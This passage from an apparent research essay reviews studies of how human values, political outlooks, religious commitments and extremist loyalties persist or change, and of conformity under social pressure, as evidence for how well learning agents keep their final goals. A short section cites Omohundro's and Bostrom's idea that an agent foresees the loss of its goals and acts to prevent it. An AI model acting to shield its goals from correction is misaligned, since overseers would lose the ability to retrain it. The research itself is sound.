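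A value's score can fall even when the person holds that value as strongly as before. Suppose Anna, at 25, rates universalism 6 out of 7 and each of eight other values 4. Her average is 4.22, so universalism is 1.78 above it. At 35 she gives the same ratings, except that benevolence has risen to 7 because of her daughter. Her average is now 4.56, so universalism is only 1.44 above it. The researchers would record a decline in her concern for distant children, even though she cares about them as much as before. The lower score correctly reflects that this concern now has more competition, which may be what matters for her donations.

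Scores can also stay the same while a final goal disappears. A woman might devote herself to ending factory farming at 25, lose all interest in animals, and devote herself to refugees at 50. If she cared about the animals for their own sake, she has lost one final goal and gained another, but her answers about fairness and the welfare of others might not change. Questions about more specific aims would reveal some of these changes. *Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals* tracks 251 people's economic, political, religious, family and other goals from age 18 to 40. The goals were moderately to highly stable in rank order, while their average importance declined. Even these categories are broad, so a man who switched parties or churches could give the same answers throughout.

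Self-reports might look stable because people repeat a settled story about themselves. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* provides some evidence against this explanation, since other people's descriptions of someone's values were no less stable over three years than self-ratings. But friends can also hold on to an outdated view of someone, and they are no better able to tell whether the person wants something for its own sake.

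To find that out, researchers would have to ask about cases in which the means would no longer serve the end. They could ask Anna at 25 whether she would still give if none of her friends knew, and at 35 whether she would start again if the mortgage were paid off.

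## Whether political outlooks settle after youth

Political opinions indicate a person's final goals less reliably than values do. A voter who turns against the minimum wage may still want the same things for the poor and have changed her mind only about how to achieve them. But political surveys cover far more questions than values surveys do, one study followed its subjects for almost fifty years, and sociologists have found ways to tell lasting changes from passing ones.

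### Two models of change

In the Italian panel, the correlation between people's value scores four years apart was about 0.86 after a correction for noise. Even if political views were equally stable over four years, their correlation over forty years could be high or low, depending on whether people whose views change tend to change back or move further away.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models. In the active updating model, a person starts from her last answer and adjusts it to whatever has happened since:

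answer now = last answer + new influences

In the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed tendency that she acquired before the survey began, and each answer departs from it only temporarily:

answer now = fixed tendency + temporary influences

Suppose a man loses his job at 40 and starts to favour higher unemployment benefits. Under the first model, he will still favour them at 50 unless something else changes his mind. Under the second, he soon drifts back to his old view.

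Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, use a form of the updating model in which a fixed proportion of each answer carries over to the next survey. If that proportion is 0.86 every four years and the spread of opinions stays the same, the correlation between answers eight years apart is 0.86², or about 0.74, and between answers forty years apart it is 0.86¹⁰, or about 0.22. In the settled model, the correlation stays at 0.86, because people are no further from their baselines after forty years than after four.

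| Years between surveys | Correlation if changes accumulate | Correlation if people return to a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

In the settled model, 83 of every 100 people who start in the more conservative half of the population are still there forty years later. In the updating model, 57 are, compared with the 50 expected by chance.

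It takes three surveys to show which model is right, because both models fit a correlation of 0.86 between the first two. With surveys four years apart, the correlation between the first and the third should be 0.74 if changes accumulate and 0.86 if they don't. Similarly, if one person scores 3 on a scale of conservatism and then 5, the best guess for her third score is about 5 if changes last, but about 4 if both scores varied temporarily around a fixed point.

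### What the surveys found

Kiley and Vaisey applied this idea to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of American adults between 2006 and 2014. Each group gave three interviews, two years apart. Kiley and Vaisey predicted each person's third answer from a weighted mix of the first two:

predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

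Here α is a constant and β shows how predictable the answers are. The weight φ distinguishes the two models. It is 0.5 if the first two answers are equally informative, as the settled model implies, and it approaches 1 if the second answer makes the first one redundant.

About 40% of the questions, 75 in total, showed no sign of updating. The other 108 showed some, but most of the weights across all the questions were between 0.5 and 0.6. One of the higher weights, 0.62, was for a question about whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If they had all been wavering, about 129 of them would have repeated the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did.

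Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people as those who changed lastingly. The true number is probably about twice as high, because the 129 would already include some people who had changed for good. If 37 people had really changed their minds and the other 220 split evenly, 147 would have repeated the new answer. But 37 people are less than 2% of the sample.

The method can miss some changes. Misread questions and careless answers look just like temporary changes of mind, so they push the weight towards 0.5. If everyone moved the same distance in the same direction, the constant would absorb the shift.

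Later tests classified the questions quite differently. Vaisey and Kiley reanalysed the same questions separately for each group of respondents, which gave them 536 sets of answers. Lersch (2023) used longer surveys from five countries and fitted a separate straight line to each person's answers, so that one person could move steadily left while another did not change. The figures for Lersch's study come from the summary by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*.

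| Study | Settled model fits best | A model with lasting change fits best | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiley and Vaisey: 183 questions over 4 years | 41% | 59% | – |
| Vaisey and Kiley: 536 sets of answers to the same questions | 71% | 16% | 13% |
| Lersch: 428 questions over 3 to 36 years | 26% | 69% | 4% |

These shares are a poor measure of how much people change. A long survey with many participants can detect a tiny change in answers to a question, which then counts as one on which people change. According to Vaisey and Kiley, adding or removing a few people can change which model fits best. The amounts of change are more consistent than the shares. In Lersch's data, people moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. At that pace, they would move by less than 0.3 in forty.

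Edelmann and colleagues measured how much of the lasting difference between people came from changes during the survey and how much was already there when it began. Across 609 questions from seven surveys, these changes accounted for a median of 9% of the difference, and at most 26%.

Even 9% could grow a great deal over a lifetime, but the surveys suggest that much of the movement slows down or reverses. If people kept moving in straight lines at the same speed, following them four times as long would multiply the variance from change by 16. Yet the average share of variance from change was 7% in the short American panels and only 10% across all the surveys, some of which ran for decades. This comparison is rough because the surveys asked different questions.

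Some opinions did change for good. People updated their views on all six General Social Survey questions about gay rights, during years when Barack Obama and other leading Democrats came out in favour of gay marriage. Public opinion on marijuana also shifted, but mainly because younger people with different views replaced older ones. The signs of updating were strongest for confidence in the executive branch of government, but this is weak evidence that people's outlooks changed, because the president changed between two of the interviews. A loyal Republican who trusted Bush's administration and distrusted Obama's may have been applying the same standard to both.

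Changes of party were more likely to last than changes in whether people called themselves liberal or conservative. Perhaps people change how they pursue their goals more readily than the goals themselves, and a liberal Republican who joins the Democrats has only changed how she pursues hers. Alternatively, a change of party may last because the person registers with the new party and makes friends there, whereas she could start calling herself a moderate without anyone noticing.

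### The impressionable years

Krosnick and Alwin (1989) used American election surveys to compare two accounts of how openness to change depends on age. Under the impressionable years hypothesis, people are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, then quickly become much less so and stay that way. Under the other, people become gradually more resistant throughout their lives. The results favoured the impressionable years hypothesis. People over 65 gave less consistent answers than the middle-aged, but Krosnick and Alwin attributed this to random error rather than real changes of mind.

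Kiley and Vaisey's results are more mixed. Of the 108 questions that showed updating, only 22 showed a fairly consistent difference between younger and older people. On eight of those, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, older people updated more. But on some important questions, such as whether other people can be trusted and whether respondents consider themselves liberal or conservative, all signs of updating disappeared after age 30. The survey also excluded anyone under 18, so it would have missed most of the changes if people form their views in childhood.

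Racial attitudes may be an example of outlooks that settle early. Henry and Sears (2009) describe symbolic racism as prejudice that combines hostility towards Black people with conservative values. They argue that people acquire these values in childhood and can still be influenced by them much later. This fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that adults showed no updating on more than half of the questions about race. However, attitudes learned early don't always last. Henry and Sears describe party allegiance as one of the most stable attitudes in long-running surveys, but even that does not stay fixed throughout adulthood.

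Peterson, Smith and Hibbing (2020) tested the old saying that people grow more conservative with age, using interviews that followed Americans from their last year of high school, in 1965, into middle age. The participants' political attitudes were very stable. When people did shift, liberals were more likely to become conservatives than conservatives were to become liberals, so the saying has some truth but exaggerates how much people change.

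It may also owe some of its popularity to people whose views never changed. A man who thought in 1985 that gay couples should have legal protection but should not marry was fairly liberal for his time. If he still thought so in 2015, his children probably considered him conservative.

### The Bennington women

The best-known study of political change in youth began at Bennington College, a women's college in Vermont. Most of its students came from wealthy, conservative families. In 1935 Theodore Newcomb, a social psychologist who taught there, started asking new students for their views on social issues, and he questioned each class again shortly before it graduated.

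Most of the teachers supported Roosevelt's New Deal, and students who shared the college's liberal outlook tended to have more prestige among their classmates. Before the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students preferred the Republican candidate, Landon, compared with 43% of second-year students and 15% of third- and fourth-year students.

Newcomb and several colleagues traced many of the women again in the early 1960s. Most were still liberal. About 60% had preferred Kennedy to Nixon in 1960, although women of their wealth and background usually voted Republican. Those who stayed liberal tended to have liberal husbands and friends, while those who married conservative men were more likely to have returned to their parents' politics.

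Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb organised a third round in 1984. According to their research proposal on Grantome, they expected to reach about 400 of the women by telephone and compare their politics at three dates over some fifty years. They published the results in *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (1991). In the 1984 election the women preferred the Democrat, Mondale, to Reagan by about three to one, while other college-educated women of their generation preferred Reagan by a similar margin.

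Many of these women changed their political views a great deal during four years at college, then most changed very little over the next 45 years, as the impressionable years hypothesis predicts. If they had remained as easy to influence as they were at 18, decades among wealthy Republicans should have led many of them to return to the views they held before college.

But perhaps the women stayed open to influence all their lives, and their husbands and friends kept influencing them in the same direction. Some who married conservatives returned to their parents' politics, which fits this explanation. It is hard to be sure, because a woman whose liberalism was already weak at 22 may have been more willing to marry a conservative. Her marriage would then be a sign that she was going to change, not the cause.

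Bennington was an unusual college, but other colleges may also settle people's views. Edelmann and colleagues compared Americans with and without a degree. On more than 80% of the questions, lasting change accounted for a smaller share of the differences among graduates than among non-graduates. The gaps were mostly small, but neither they nor the Dutch data on values suggest that more educated people revise their outlook more often.

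### Whether circumstances hold people in place

Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, describes two different explanations for why adults' political outlooks are stable. Their early experiences may have given them dispositions that later events can hardly change. Or their outlooks may be stable because their jobs, families and friends are stable, in which case a big change in their circumstances should change their politics too.

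Keskintürk tested this with four long-running surveys from Germany, Switzerland and Britain, looking at six events: marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. For each event, Keskintürk compared how people's answers changed afterwards with how answers changed over the same period among similar people who had not yet had that experience or never had it. The comparison used 40 measures of political views, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

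The median effect was 0.01, a hundredth of the scale. First jobs had the clearest effects, moving some views on immigration by 0.08 to 0.10, mostly in a conservative direction. A few effects of marriage and parenthood on views about gender roles appeared only years later. On this evidence, having a daughter would probably not have changed Anna's politics much, but it might have changed how much she cared about distant children compared with her own.

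These averages could hide changes in opposite directions, for example if unemployment made some people more left-wing and others more right-wing. About a tenth of the trends in individual respondents' answers did cover more than half the scale, although noise must account for some of this.

Marriage and retirement also leave much of a person's political environment unchanged. A socialist who marries another socialist still hears the same opinions at home. The results therefore count against the idea that major life events usually change people's politics, but they don't show what would have happened to the Bennington women if all their friends had been Republicans.

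### Settling and the persistence claim

The stability of adults' political outlooks is some evidence for the persistence claim. Between 30 and 70, people learn new trades, bring up children and live through wars and recessions, yet most keep roughly the same outlook. This suggests that an agent whose goals come from experience can keep learning for decades without losing them. It also counts somewhat against Totschnig, who expects a better understanding of the world to change what an intelligent agent wants. If it usually did so in humans, lasting changes in outlook should be more common among adults.

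The years before 30 suggest that minds can change their goals as they become more capable, because people's abilities grow fastest when they are young, which is also when their outlook seems most open to change. A typical Bennington College student knew more at 21 than at 17 and also wanted a different kind of society.

Many teenagers may only be repeating their parents' opinions and have no political goals of their own to lose. A defender of the claim that real goals last could say this was true of her at 17, but would need a way to tell which 17-year-olds had real goals without waiting to see who changed. Otherwise the claim would be true by definition.

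Settling also doesn't confirm Omohundro's and Bostrom's explanation of why goals last. They expect an agent to foresee the loss of its goals and act to prevent it. People's outlooks could settle without any such effort, just because their brains become less malleable or their surroundings stop changing. The young Republicans who went to Bennington presumably didn't foresee how the college would affect their politics, and some might have gone elsewhere if they had.

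Why adults' political outlooks settle matters for predicting whether other agents that learn their goals will keep them. If adults settle because their brains become less malleable, a machine that kept learning at full speed might never settle. If they settle because their surroundings stay the same, even a mind that had kept its goals for decades might lose them in a new environment. Studying people who leave a closed religious community at 45 would test these explanations better than studying people who marry or retire, because those who leave find themselves among almost entirely different people at once.

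## What changes when people convert, lose their faith or leave an extremist group

Americans who leave their childhood religion usually do so young. *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) reports that 35% of American adults have left the religion of their childhood, while 56% still identify with it. Of those who switched, 85% told the Pew Research Center that they had done so by the age of 30, and 46% had done so as children or teenagers. Young respondents have not had time to switch late, but even people over 65 were far more likely to have switched before 30 than after. In a separate Pew survey of 36 countries, summarised by The Washington Times (2025), just under 30% of people in the United States and half in South Korea had left their childhood religion.

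Religious switching is common, and it mostly happens at the age when political outlooks are also unsettled. Like leaving an extremist group, it seems to bear more directly on the claim that minds keep their goals than changing party does, because many believers want to serve God, and many extremists want their group to win, as ends in themselves.

People can change creed dramatically and keep the same final goal. Suppose a man is a fervent communist at 20 and a fervent Catholic at 35. Perhaps he once wanted the revolution for its own sake and now wants to serve God for God's sake. Or perhaps at both ages he wanted to belong to a close group that told him how to live, and the Church does this better than the party did. In that case, the party and the Church were both means to the same final goal. Knowing whether he would have left the party at 20 for another group that met this need equally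 well would help distinguish the two explanations.

If the lasting need in the second reading is as vague as "meaning", every possible change of creed will fit that reading. To be worth testing, it has to predict something, for instance that people leave a group when it fails to meet a particular need, or that they bring the same kind of commitment to the next one.

### Converts before and after

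In *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) reviewed the research on converts, looking at each level of personality separately. They concluded that conversion hardly affects basic traits such as extraversion and emotional stability, but can profoundly change a person's goals, feelings, attitudes, behaviour, identity and sense of what life is for. This seemed to be true of sudden and gradual conversions, and of new religious movements as well as old religions. If they are right, a calm, sociable atheist who becomes a Christian will usually stay calm and sociable but want different things.

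*In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, by Hui, Cheung and colleagues, followed Chinese participants for three years, questioning them before anyone knew who would convert. Most of the research that Hui and colleagues reviewed was retrospective. They recruited participants through churches, universities and Facebook. Of the 455 who were not Protestants at the start, 46 called themselves Christians at the end. Hui and colleagues compared these converts, whose average age was about 24, with 92 similar people who had been Christians throughout and 92 who had never been.

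At the start of the study, the future converts did not differ reliably from other non-Christians in personality or values, so there is little sign that they chose a religion to suit values they already had. Having religious friends did not predict conversion either. The only clear predictor was believing that only one religion is true, which multiplied the odds of converting by about 19.

Three years later, the groups had changed differently on five of Schwartz's ten values:

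| Value | Converts | Other groups | Share of variation in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Rose | Fell slightly among Christians | 5.7% |
| Achievement | Fell | Fell less steeply | 4.0% |
| Benevolence | Rose | Fell in both | 3.8% |
| Conformity | Fell | No comparable fall | 3.5% |
| Power | Little change | Rose among non-believers | 3.5% |

The last column shows what share of the variation in how much people changed is associated with their group. These effects are modest. If changes in benevolence followed a bell curve, about 67% of converts came to value it more, compared with about 38% of non-believers.

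Chance alone would produce a difference this clear in an average of about 0.5 of the ten values, but five showed one, so some of the changes are probably real. However, the result for power comes from the non-believers. The rise in tradition may also mean less than it seems, because Schwartz's items for tradition include being devout, which a new Christian would rate higher almost by definition. Conformity moved away from the level typical of Christians, and Hui and colleagues speculate that this is because joining a religious minority in a secular society requires some willingness to stand out.

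The rise in benevolence is the best evidence here that converts come to want something new. But Hui and colleagues measured values only at the beginning and end of the study, so the converts' values could have changed before or after they converted. Their personalities changed no more than other people's did, as Paloutzian and colleagues would expect.

A Dutch survey with 11 rounds and about 20,000 participants gives a better idea of the order of events. In *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion*, Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2024) identified 181 participants who converted to Christianity. As their conversion approached, they prayed more and went to more services, but their belief in God did not increase. This resembles Turner's atheist, who came to value religion by going to church, and is a poor match for someone who first becomes convinced that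 God exists and then rearranges her life. But some of the 181 may have believed in God for years and only lacked a church, in which case converting would have given them a new way to pursue a goal they already had.

Beider's *The Zeal of the Convert Revisited* compared converts with lifelong members of the same religion in a large American survey from 2014. Converts tended to be less committed, except those raised in strict denominations, who were more zealous than the lifelong members of the religion they joined. If people simply moved a need for commitment from one creed to the next, converts in general should have been at least as committed as lifelong members. A strict upbringing may leave a style of commitment that survives a change of creed, but most converts show no sign of one.

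New religious movements have a reputation for changing people much faster. The sociologist Eileen Barker tested this in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), her study of the Unification Church in Britain. *Stepping Out of the Ivory Tower* (Barker 2011) describes how she obtained a complete list of the British members, interviewed a random sample of them, usually for eight hours or more, and lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time. BRIN, a catalogue of British surveys on religion, lists her questionnaires from 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend.

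According to a review in The Spectator (1984), 10% of those who attended a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. All the attenders had volunteered, so they were probably more open to the movement than most people. The 6% who joined but didn't stay may have acquired a new final goal and lost it within two years, but it seems more likely that they were trying out a way of life. Even the 4% who stayed might have done so mainly for companionship.

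### Losing a faith

When Alper and colleagues asked Americans why they had left their childhood religion, 46% said an extremely or very important reason was that they no longer believed its teachings. This is a change of belief, like Anna's when she reads that many of the nets go unused, although the belief is much more central. For 38%, an equally important reason was that the religion had not been important in their lives, which suggests that they had no religious final goal to lose. The same share said they had gradually drifted away. These figures overlap because people could give several reasons.

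Some people who leave a religion describe a lasting need. Of those who joined another religion, 45% said their old one had not met their spiritual needs. But most people who left a religion did not replace it with another. Among American adults, 20% have left for no religion, while 10% have switched to a different one.

Streib and Keller's *The Variety of Deconversion Experiences* uses "deconversion" to mean losing or leaving a faith and lists five elements: the loss of religious experiences, intellectual doubt, moral criticism, emotional suffering and leaving the community. Moral criticism often implies that some value has survived. For example, a woman who leaves her church because it protected an abusive priest is judging it by a standard she still holds and may well have learned there. About a third of the leavers in Alper's survey cited scandals involving religious leaders.

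People who leave a religion are often less religious than others well before they say they have left. Chen and Streib (2026), in *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion*, compared leavers and stayers among 502 Germans and Americans, using measurements from about eight years before and eight years after the leavers' deconversion. At the first measurement, the leavers already rated themselves as less religious and put less trust in their religion's texts and teachings. However, an earlier abstract by Chen and Streib counts the eight years from when people reported having left, not from when they left. Since most Americans who leave do so young, some participants may have left before the first measurement.

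The same data are relevant to whether thinking changes people's goals. Leavers enjoyed difficult thinking more than stayers did, but Chen and Streib identify this as an outcome of leaving, not a predictor. *Tides of Religion* (2025), a review from Brigham Young University, adds that Americans with a college education may be less likely to leave. But openness to new experience did predict leaving, so a curious temperament may matter more than education.

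In *Psychological changes during faith exit*, Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018) followed 632 Chinese Protestants who all called themselves Christians at the start, 188 of whom left the faith within three years. Jarrett (2018), in *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?*, reports that the future leavers already valued conformity, tradition and benevolence less than the others did, and self-direction, pleasure and power more. Afterwards their values changed in much the same way as those of people who stayed, except that stimulation became more important to them. Hui and colleagues conclude that leavers' values may start to change long before they leave. But many of the leavers, who were mostly students, may never have held typically Christian values and may only have kept the label from home.

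Religious labels are an unreliable guide to what people want. In a New Zealand panel that McDonald analysed, 6% of people with a religion reported none three years later, while 15% of those without one reported having one. He also found that people who choose "No Religion" may still have religious beliefs. Gudrun and Werner, a couple described in the John Templeton Foundation's *Faith Journeys Are Fluid*, belonged to a charismatic church in 2003 and had left it ten years later. They still read the Bible, and Gudrun went to a women's Bible study. A survey of church membership would show only that they had left, although their religious goals may not have changed.

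Some people who leave later come back. Deseret News (2024) gives estimates of the share who return ranging from 17.4% to 29%, based mainly on early adulthood. Nobody has good figures on how many return at 60 or 70.

Some evidence supports the idea that people leave because a need has gone unmet. *Predicting deconversion* (Streib and Chen, 2024) found that people with little sense of purpose, low self-acceptance and poor relationships were more likely to leave later. But leaving doesn't reliably help. In the study of Chinese Protestants, symptoms of distress at first improved in about half of leavers and got worse in the other half.

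### What a religion leaves behind

Habits and attitudes that a religion taught may outlast belief in it. *Religious residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2020) compared people who were religious, people who used to be and people who never had been. Its three studies used nationally representative samples from the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong, and found evidence that religion had a lasting influence on the formerly religious. According to Young's account of the research, people who lost their religion were more likely to keep volunteering than to stop.

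Suppose a woman works at a food bank because she thinks God wants her to, and she carries on after she stops believing in God. She can no longer be helping hungry people as a means of obeying him. Either she had also always cared about them for their own sake, or helping them began as a means and has become an end. The second possibility is a real change of final goal, but an unusual one, because nobody watching her behaviour would notice it.

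Young mentions a rival explanation, that being a volunteer is its own identity, which people tend to keep whether or not they are religious. Parents who take their children to church may also be more likely to teach them to volunteer, which complicates the comparison with people who were never religious. Religion's influence may also fade. In their earlier abstract, Chen and Streib write that signs of residue in their data "appear to be overturned" as religion becomes irrelevant to people's lives.

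### Leaving an extremist group

Researchers on terrorism distinguish disengagement, which means giving up extremist activities and contacts, from deradicalisation, which is a more complete change in thinking. *Addicted to Hate* (Simi, Blee and colleagues, 2017) cites John Horgan's 2009 work for this distinction. Anna disengaged from her cause when she cancelled her standing order, but it is unclear whether she stopped caring about it.

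A man can leave a neo-Nazi gang because he is exhausted or in prison and still share its goals. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Desistance from Right-Wing Extremism*, a summary of Simi's project, describes violent members who burned out and others who developed moral doubts, for instance after seeing television coverage of the casualties of the Oklahoma City bombing. Burnout makes a goal harder to pursue without changing it. Doubts about the casualties suggest that a member also cared about something else, which the movement had not destroyed.

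Simi and colleagues interviewed 89 former members of American white supremacist groups, including the Ku Klux Klan and racist skinhead gangs, who had belonged for three to 21 years. None still identified with the movement, but 74 described leaving as substantially difficult, 62 reported some kind of relapse or urges to return to hate, and 35 called hate an addiction.

Many of the former members' old reactions returned without warning. Teddy, a man in the study, gets goose bumps when he sees a swastika in a war film. Jackson, who had left more than 15 years earlier and become a civil rights activist, flew into a rage when he heard that his daughter was seeing a Latino man. It took him about half an hour to realise what he had done. Darren, a truck driver, has to stop himself when a driver he takes to be Mexican cuts him off, and reminds himself that he is not that person any more.

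Whether Jackson's final goal changed depends on what counts as a final goal. If it is what he judges outcomes by when he has time to think, he lost the old goal years ago, and his rage is more like an unwanted craving. But if a learned goal is only a disposition, he has both the old goal and the new one, and the situation determines which of them controls what he does. Shard theory would predict something like the second case. The interviews weren't designed to test that theory, but they make it harder to assume a learned goal must be either kept or lost.

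Teddy, who turned to Christianity, thinks his faith meets the same need that extremism once did. He says he "exchanged one idol for another". Simi and colleagues agree that his thinking kept much the same form while its content changed. But for other people, the content matters more than the form. Someone Teddy might once have attacked is much safer now, even if the need behind his beliefs is the same.

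### Stories told afterwards

Simi and colleagues interviewed all 89 former white supremacists after they had left. The researchers warn that people reconstruct memories each time they recall them, and that calling hate an addiction may partly excuse what someone did. They also recruited many of the interviewees through referrals, including from other interviewees, so the 89 do not represent everyone who leaves.

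Converts are also expected to say that they changed. Christians have sung for centuries about being lost and then found, and a congregation will probably be disappointed if a new member says she was much the same before. To see how much this expectation affects converts' memories, researchers can compare those memories with measurements from before the conversion. For *Personality change following religious conversion* (2011), 60 Slovak converts described their present personalities and, from memory, their earlier ones. People close to them also described the converts' present and earlier personalities.

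| Trait | Slovak converts, from memory | Chinese converts, measured before and after | Dutch converts, measured before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | Improved | Changed no more than in others | Fell slightly |
| Extraversion | Rose | Changed no more than in others | Fell slightly |
| Agreeableness | Rose | Changed no more than in others | Fell slightly |
| Conscientiousness | Rose | Changed no more than in others | No clear change |

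The Slovak converts may have had more intense experiences than the others, because the researchers chose people who said they had been through a conversion. But the same pattern would appear if memory exaggerates the improvement. Friends can't do much to verify a convert's memory, because they have usually heard the convert's story many times.

The memories of people who leave a religion may be biased in the opposite direction. Alper and colleagues found that 69% of people who remembered a mostly negative religious childhood now had no religion, compared with 10% of those who remembered a positive one. Bad experiences probably drive some people away, but Alper and colleagues point out that people who leave may also come to remember their childhoods more negatively.

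Interviewing people soon after they leave a group still does not show what they wanted before leaving. In Streib's original project, interviewers began by asking people who had recently left a religious group what had happened before and after the change. Bielefeld University reports that the researchers invited everyone back ten years later but re-interviewed only 53. Comparing the two interviews shows how a person's story has changed, but both took place after the person had left.

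The Dutch panel and the two studies by Hui and colleagues are the best evidence on this point, because they surveyed people before the change. They found mostly small shifts, and the leavers' values were already different at the start. This counts against the idea that conversion usually gives people new final goals. It does not rule out that conversion sometimes does, since the typical convert in these studies is someone who began to give a different answer about their religion, and a person who joins a closed sect probably stops answering surveys.

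Nobody has comparable measurements of people from before they became white supremacists, so the interviews are the main evidence on how completely such people change. The relapses that interviewees describe are more credible than claims of a clean break would be, even if talk of addiction makes a convenient excuse. Jackson, for example, is now a civil rights activist and had little to gain by telling an interviewer how he had treated his daughter.

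## Whether social pressure changes values or only behaviour

A former skinhead who tells his parole officer that he no longer hates anyone may mean it, or he may only want to stay out of prison. Comparing this with what he tells his old friends when the officer can't hear would help show which. Psychologists have used versions of this test since the 1950s, because people under pressure often say things they don't believe.

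### Compliance, identification and internalisation

Social psychologists still use three terms that Kelman (1958) set out in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*. In compliance, a person goes along with others to win a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment. In identification, she goes along because doing so is part of a relationship that helps define who she is, such as belonging to a circle of friends. In internalisation, she accepts the new view because it fits values she already has. The three predict different behaviour once the pressure stops:

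| | Others are watching | Unobserved, but thinking of the relationship | Unobserved, with the relationship out of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Goes along | Stops | Stops |
| Identification | Goes along | Goes along | Stops |
| Internalisation | Goes along | Goes along | Goes along |

Anna's donations may have lapsed because she moved away from her donor friends. If she would have skipped payments when they couldn't find out, she was complying. If she gave even when they couldn't find out, but lost interest after she moved away, she was identifying with them. If she had internalised their view, moving should have made no difference.

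In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) describes testing the model on Black first-year college students. They heard a recorded interview about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. Depending on the version, the speaker seemed to have power over them, be attractive, be a credible expert, or none of these. The students then gave their opinions under the three conditions in the table. As Kelman predicted, the powerful speaker's influence depended on surveillance and the attractive speaker's on a reminder of the speaker, while the expert's depended on neither.

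In an earlier experiment, Kelman had schoolchildren hear a message about comic books that contradicted their opinions and then write essays giving their own views. He strongly encouraged some of them to support the message and promised an attractive reward. These children agreed with it most often in their essays, but children with more freedom changed their opinions more on a separate questionnaire.

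Internalisation, as Kelman defines it, leaves a person's final goals unchanged, even though it sounds like the deepest kind of change. An expert persuades someone by changing her beliefs about how to get what she already wants. A donor who reads a report and switches from funding bed nets to funding vaccines has internalised its advice and still wants to save children. A new final goal seems more likely to start as compliance or identification and then persist after the original reason for it is gone, as it did for Turner's churchgoing atheist. To detect such a goal, researchers would have to check again after the relationship that prompted it had ended.

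### Judging lines in a group

Solomon Asch wanted to know whether people would deny what they could plainly see if everyone around them did. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports on 123 male students who each joined a group of seven to nine and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The other members were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) reports that people judging alone were right more than 99% of the time. When the rest of the group was wrong, the students gave the group's answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never did, while some did so on nearly every trial.

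Asch interviewed each student afterwards. Some who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right. Some hadn't wanted to spoil his results. Others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. All who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason to be careful with people's own accounts of how much others influence them. Some who held out came to believe that the group was right but felt obliged to report what they saw, so their beliefs changed without a change in their behaviour.

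Having one truthful partner also weakened the pressure, and students made only a quarter as many errors. If the partner joined the majority after six trials, students then made about as many errors as those who had been alone throughout. Errors rose less if he left, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, so his support still had some effect for at least a few minutes after he was gone.

Fear of standing out probably explains only part of the yielding. Deutsch and Gerard predicted in 1955 that this kind of pressure would weaken when nobody could tell whose answer was whose. But in Crutchfield's experiments from the same period, the group still had a large effect on people who answered anonymously. Under group pressure, 58% agreed that society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 19% of people answering alone. Perhaps people under pressure took the others' answers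 as evidence. Public and private answers are hard to compare, however. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out that the participant in a private condition usually writes an answer while everyone else speaks aloud, and this difference may affect the result.

In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Asch's experiment with 202 people, mostly students, in Bern. When the rest of the group gave a wrong answer, participants also answered wrongly 33% of the time. This fell to 25% when each correct answer earned a Swiss franc. Scores on a short intelligence test made no reliable difference to how often participants conformed.

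Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions, to which the rest of the group unanimously answered yes or no. When the group said trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said so too, compared with 29% when the group said they shouldn't. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points, so roughly 38% of people gave an answer that depended on the group, though many of them would have agreed with whichever group they got. Franzen and Mader note that the participants may rarely have thought about these questions. They report no later test of what participants thought in private, so the experiment shows how much groups change what people say about politics, but not whether anyone's opinion changed.

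### Prisoners in Korea and China

During the Korean War, Chinese captors put far more pressure on American prisoners, and for much longer. The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners in 1953. Global Dashboard's *Coercive persuasion* (2007) describes how the captors began by seeking minor acts of disloyalty. A prisoner might admit that America had faults, then write and sign a list of them, then read it out in a discussion group or on the radio. Schein found that only a few men avoided collaborating altogether. Most did things that seemed trivial to them at the time.

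Their beliefs changed much less. *Coercive Persuasion*, the 1961 book by Schein and colleagues, concludes that the indoctrination was not very effective but the social control was. Of several thousand surviving American prisoners, 21 refused to go home. *A Cold Conflict amid a Hot War*, a University of Virginia dissertation, reports that Chinese and American camp authorities both realised in 1951 that their ideological indoctrination programmes were futile, and turned to other ways of controlling prisoners.

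Some of the returning men may have hidden views they had picked up, because a soldier being interviewed by his own army in 1953 had good reasons to deny any sympathy for communism. They were still under social pressure, but now in the opposite direction. But if many had come to want a communist America for its own sake, more of them would presumably have acted on it later, when nobody was interviewing them.

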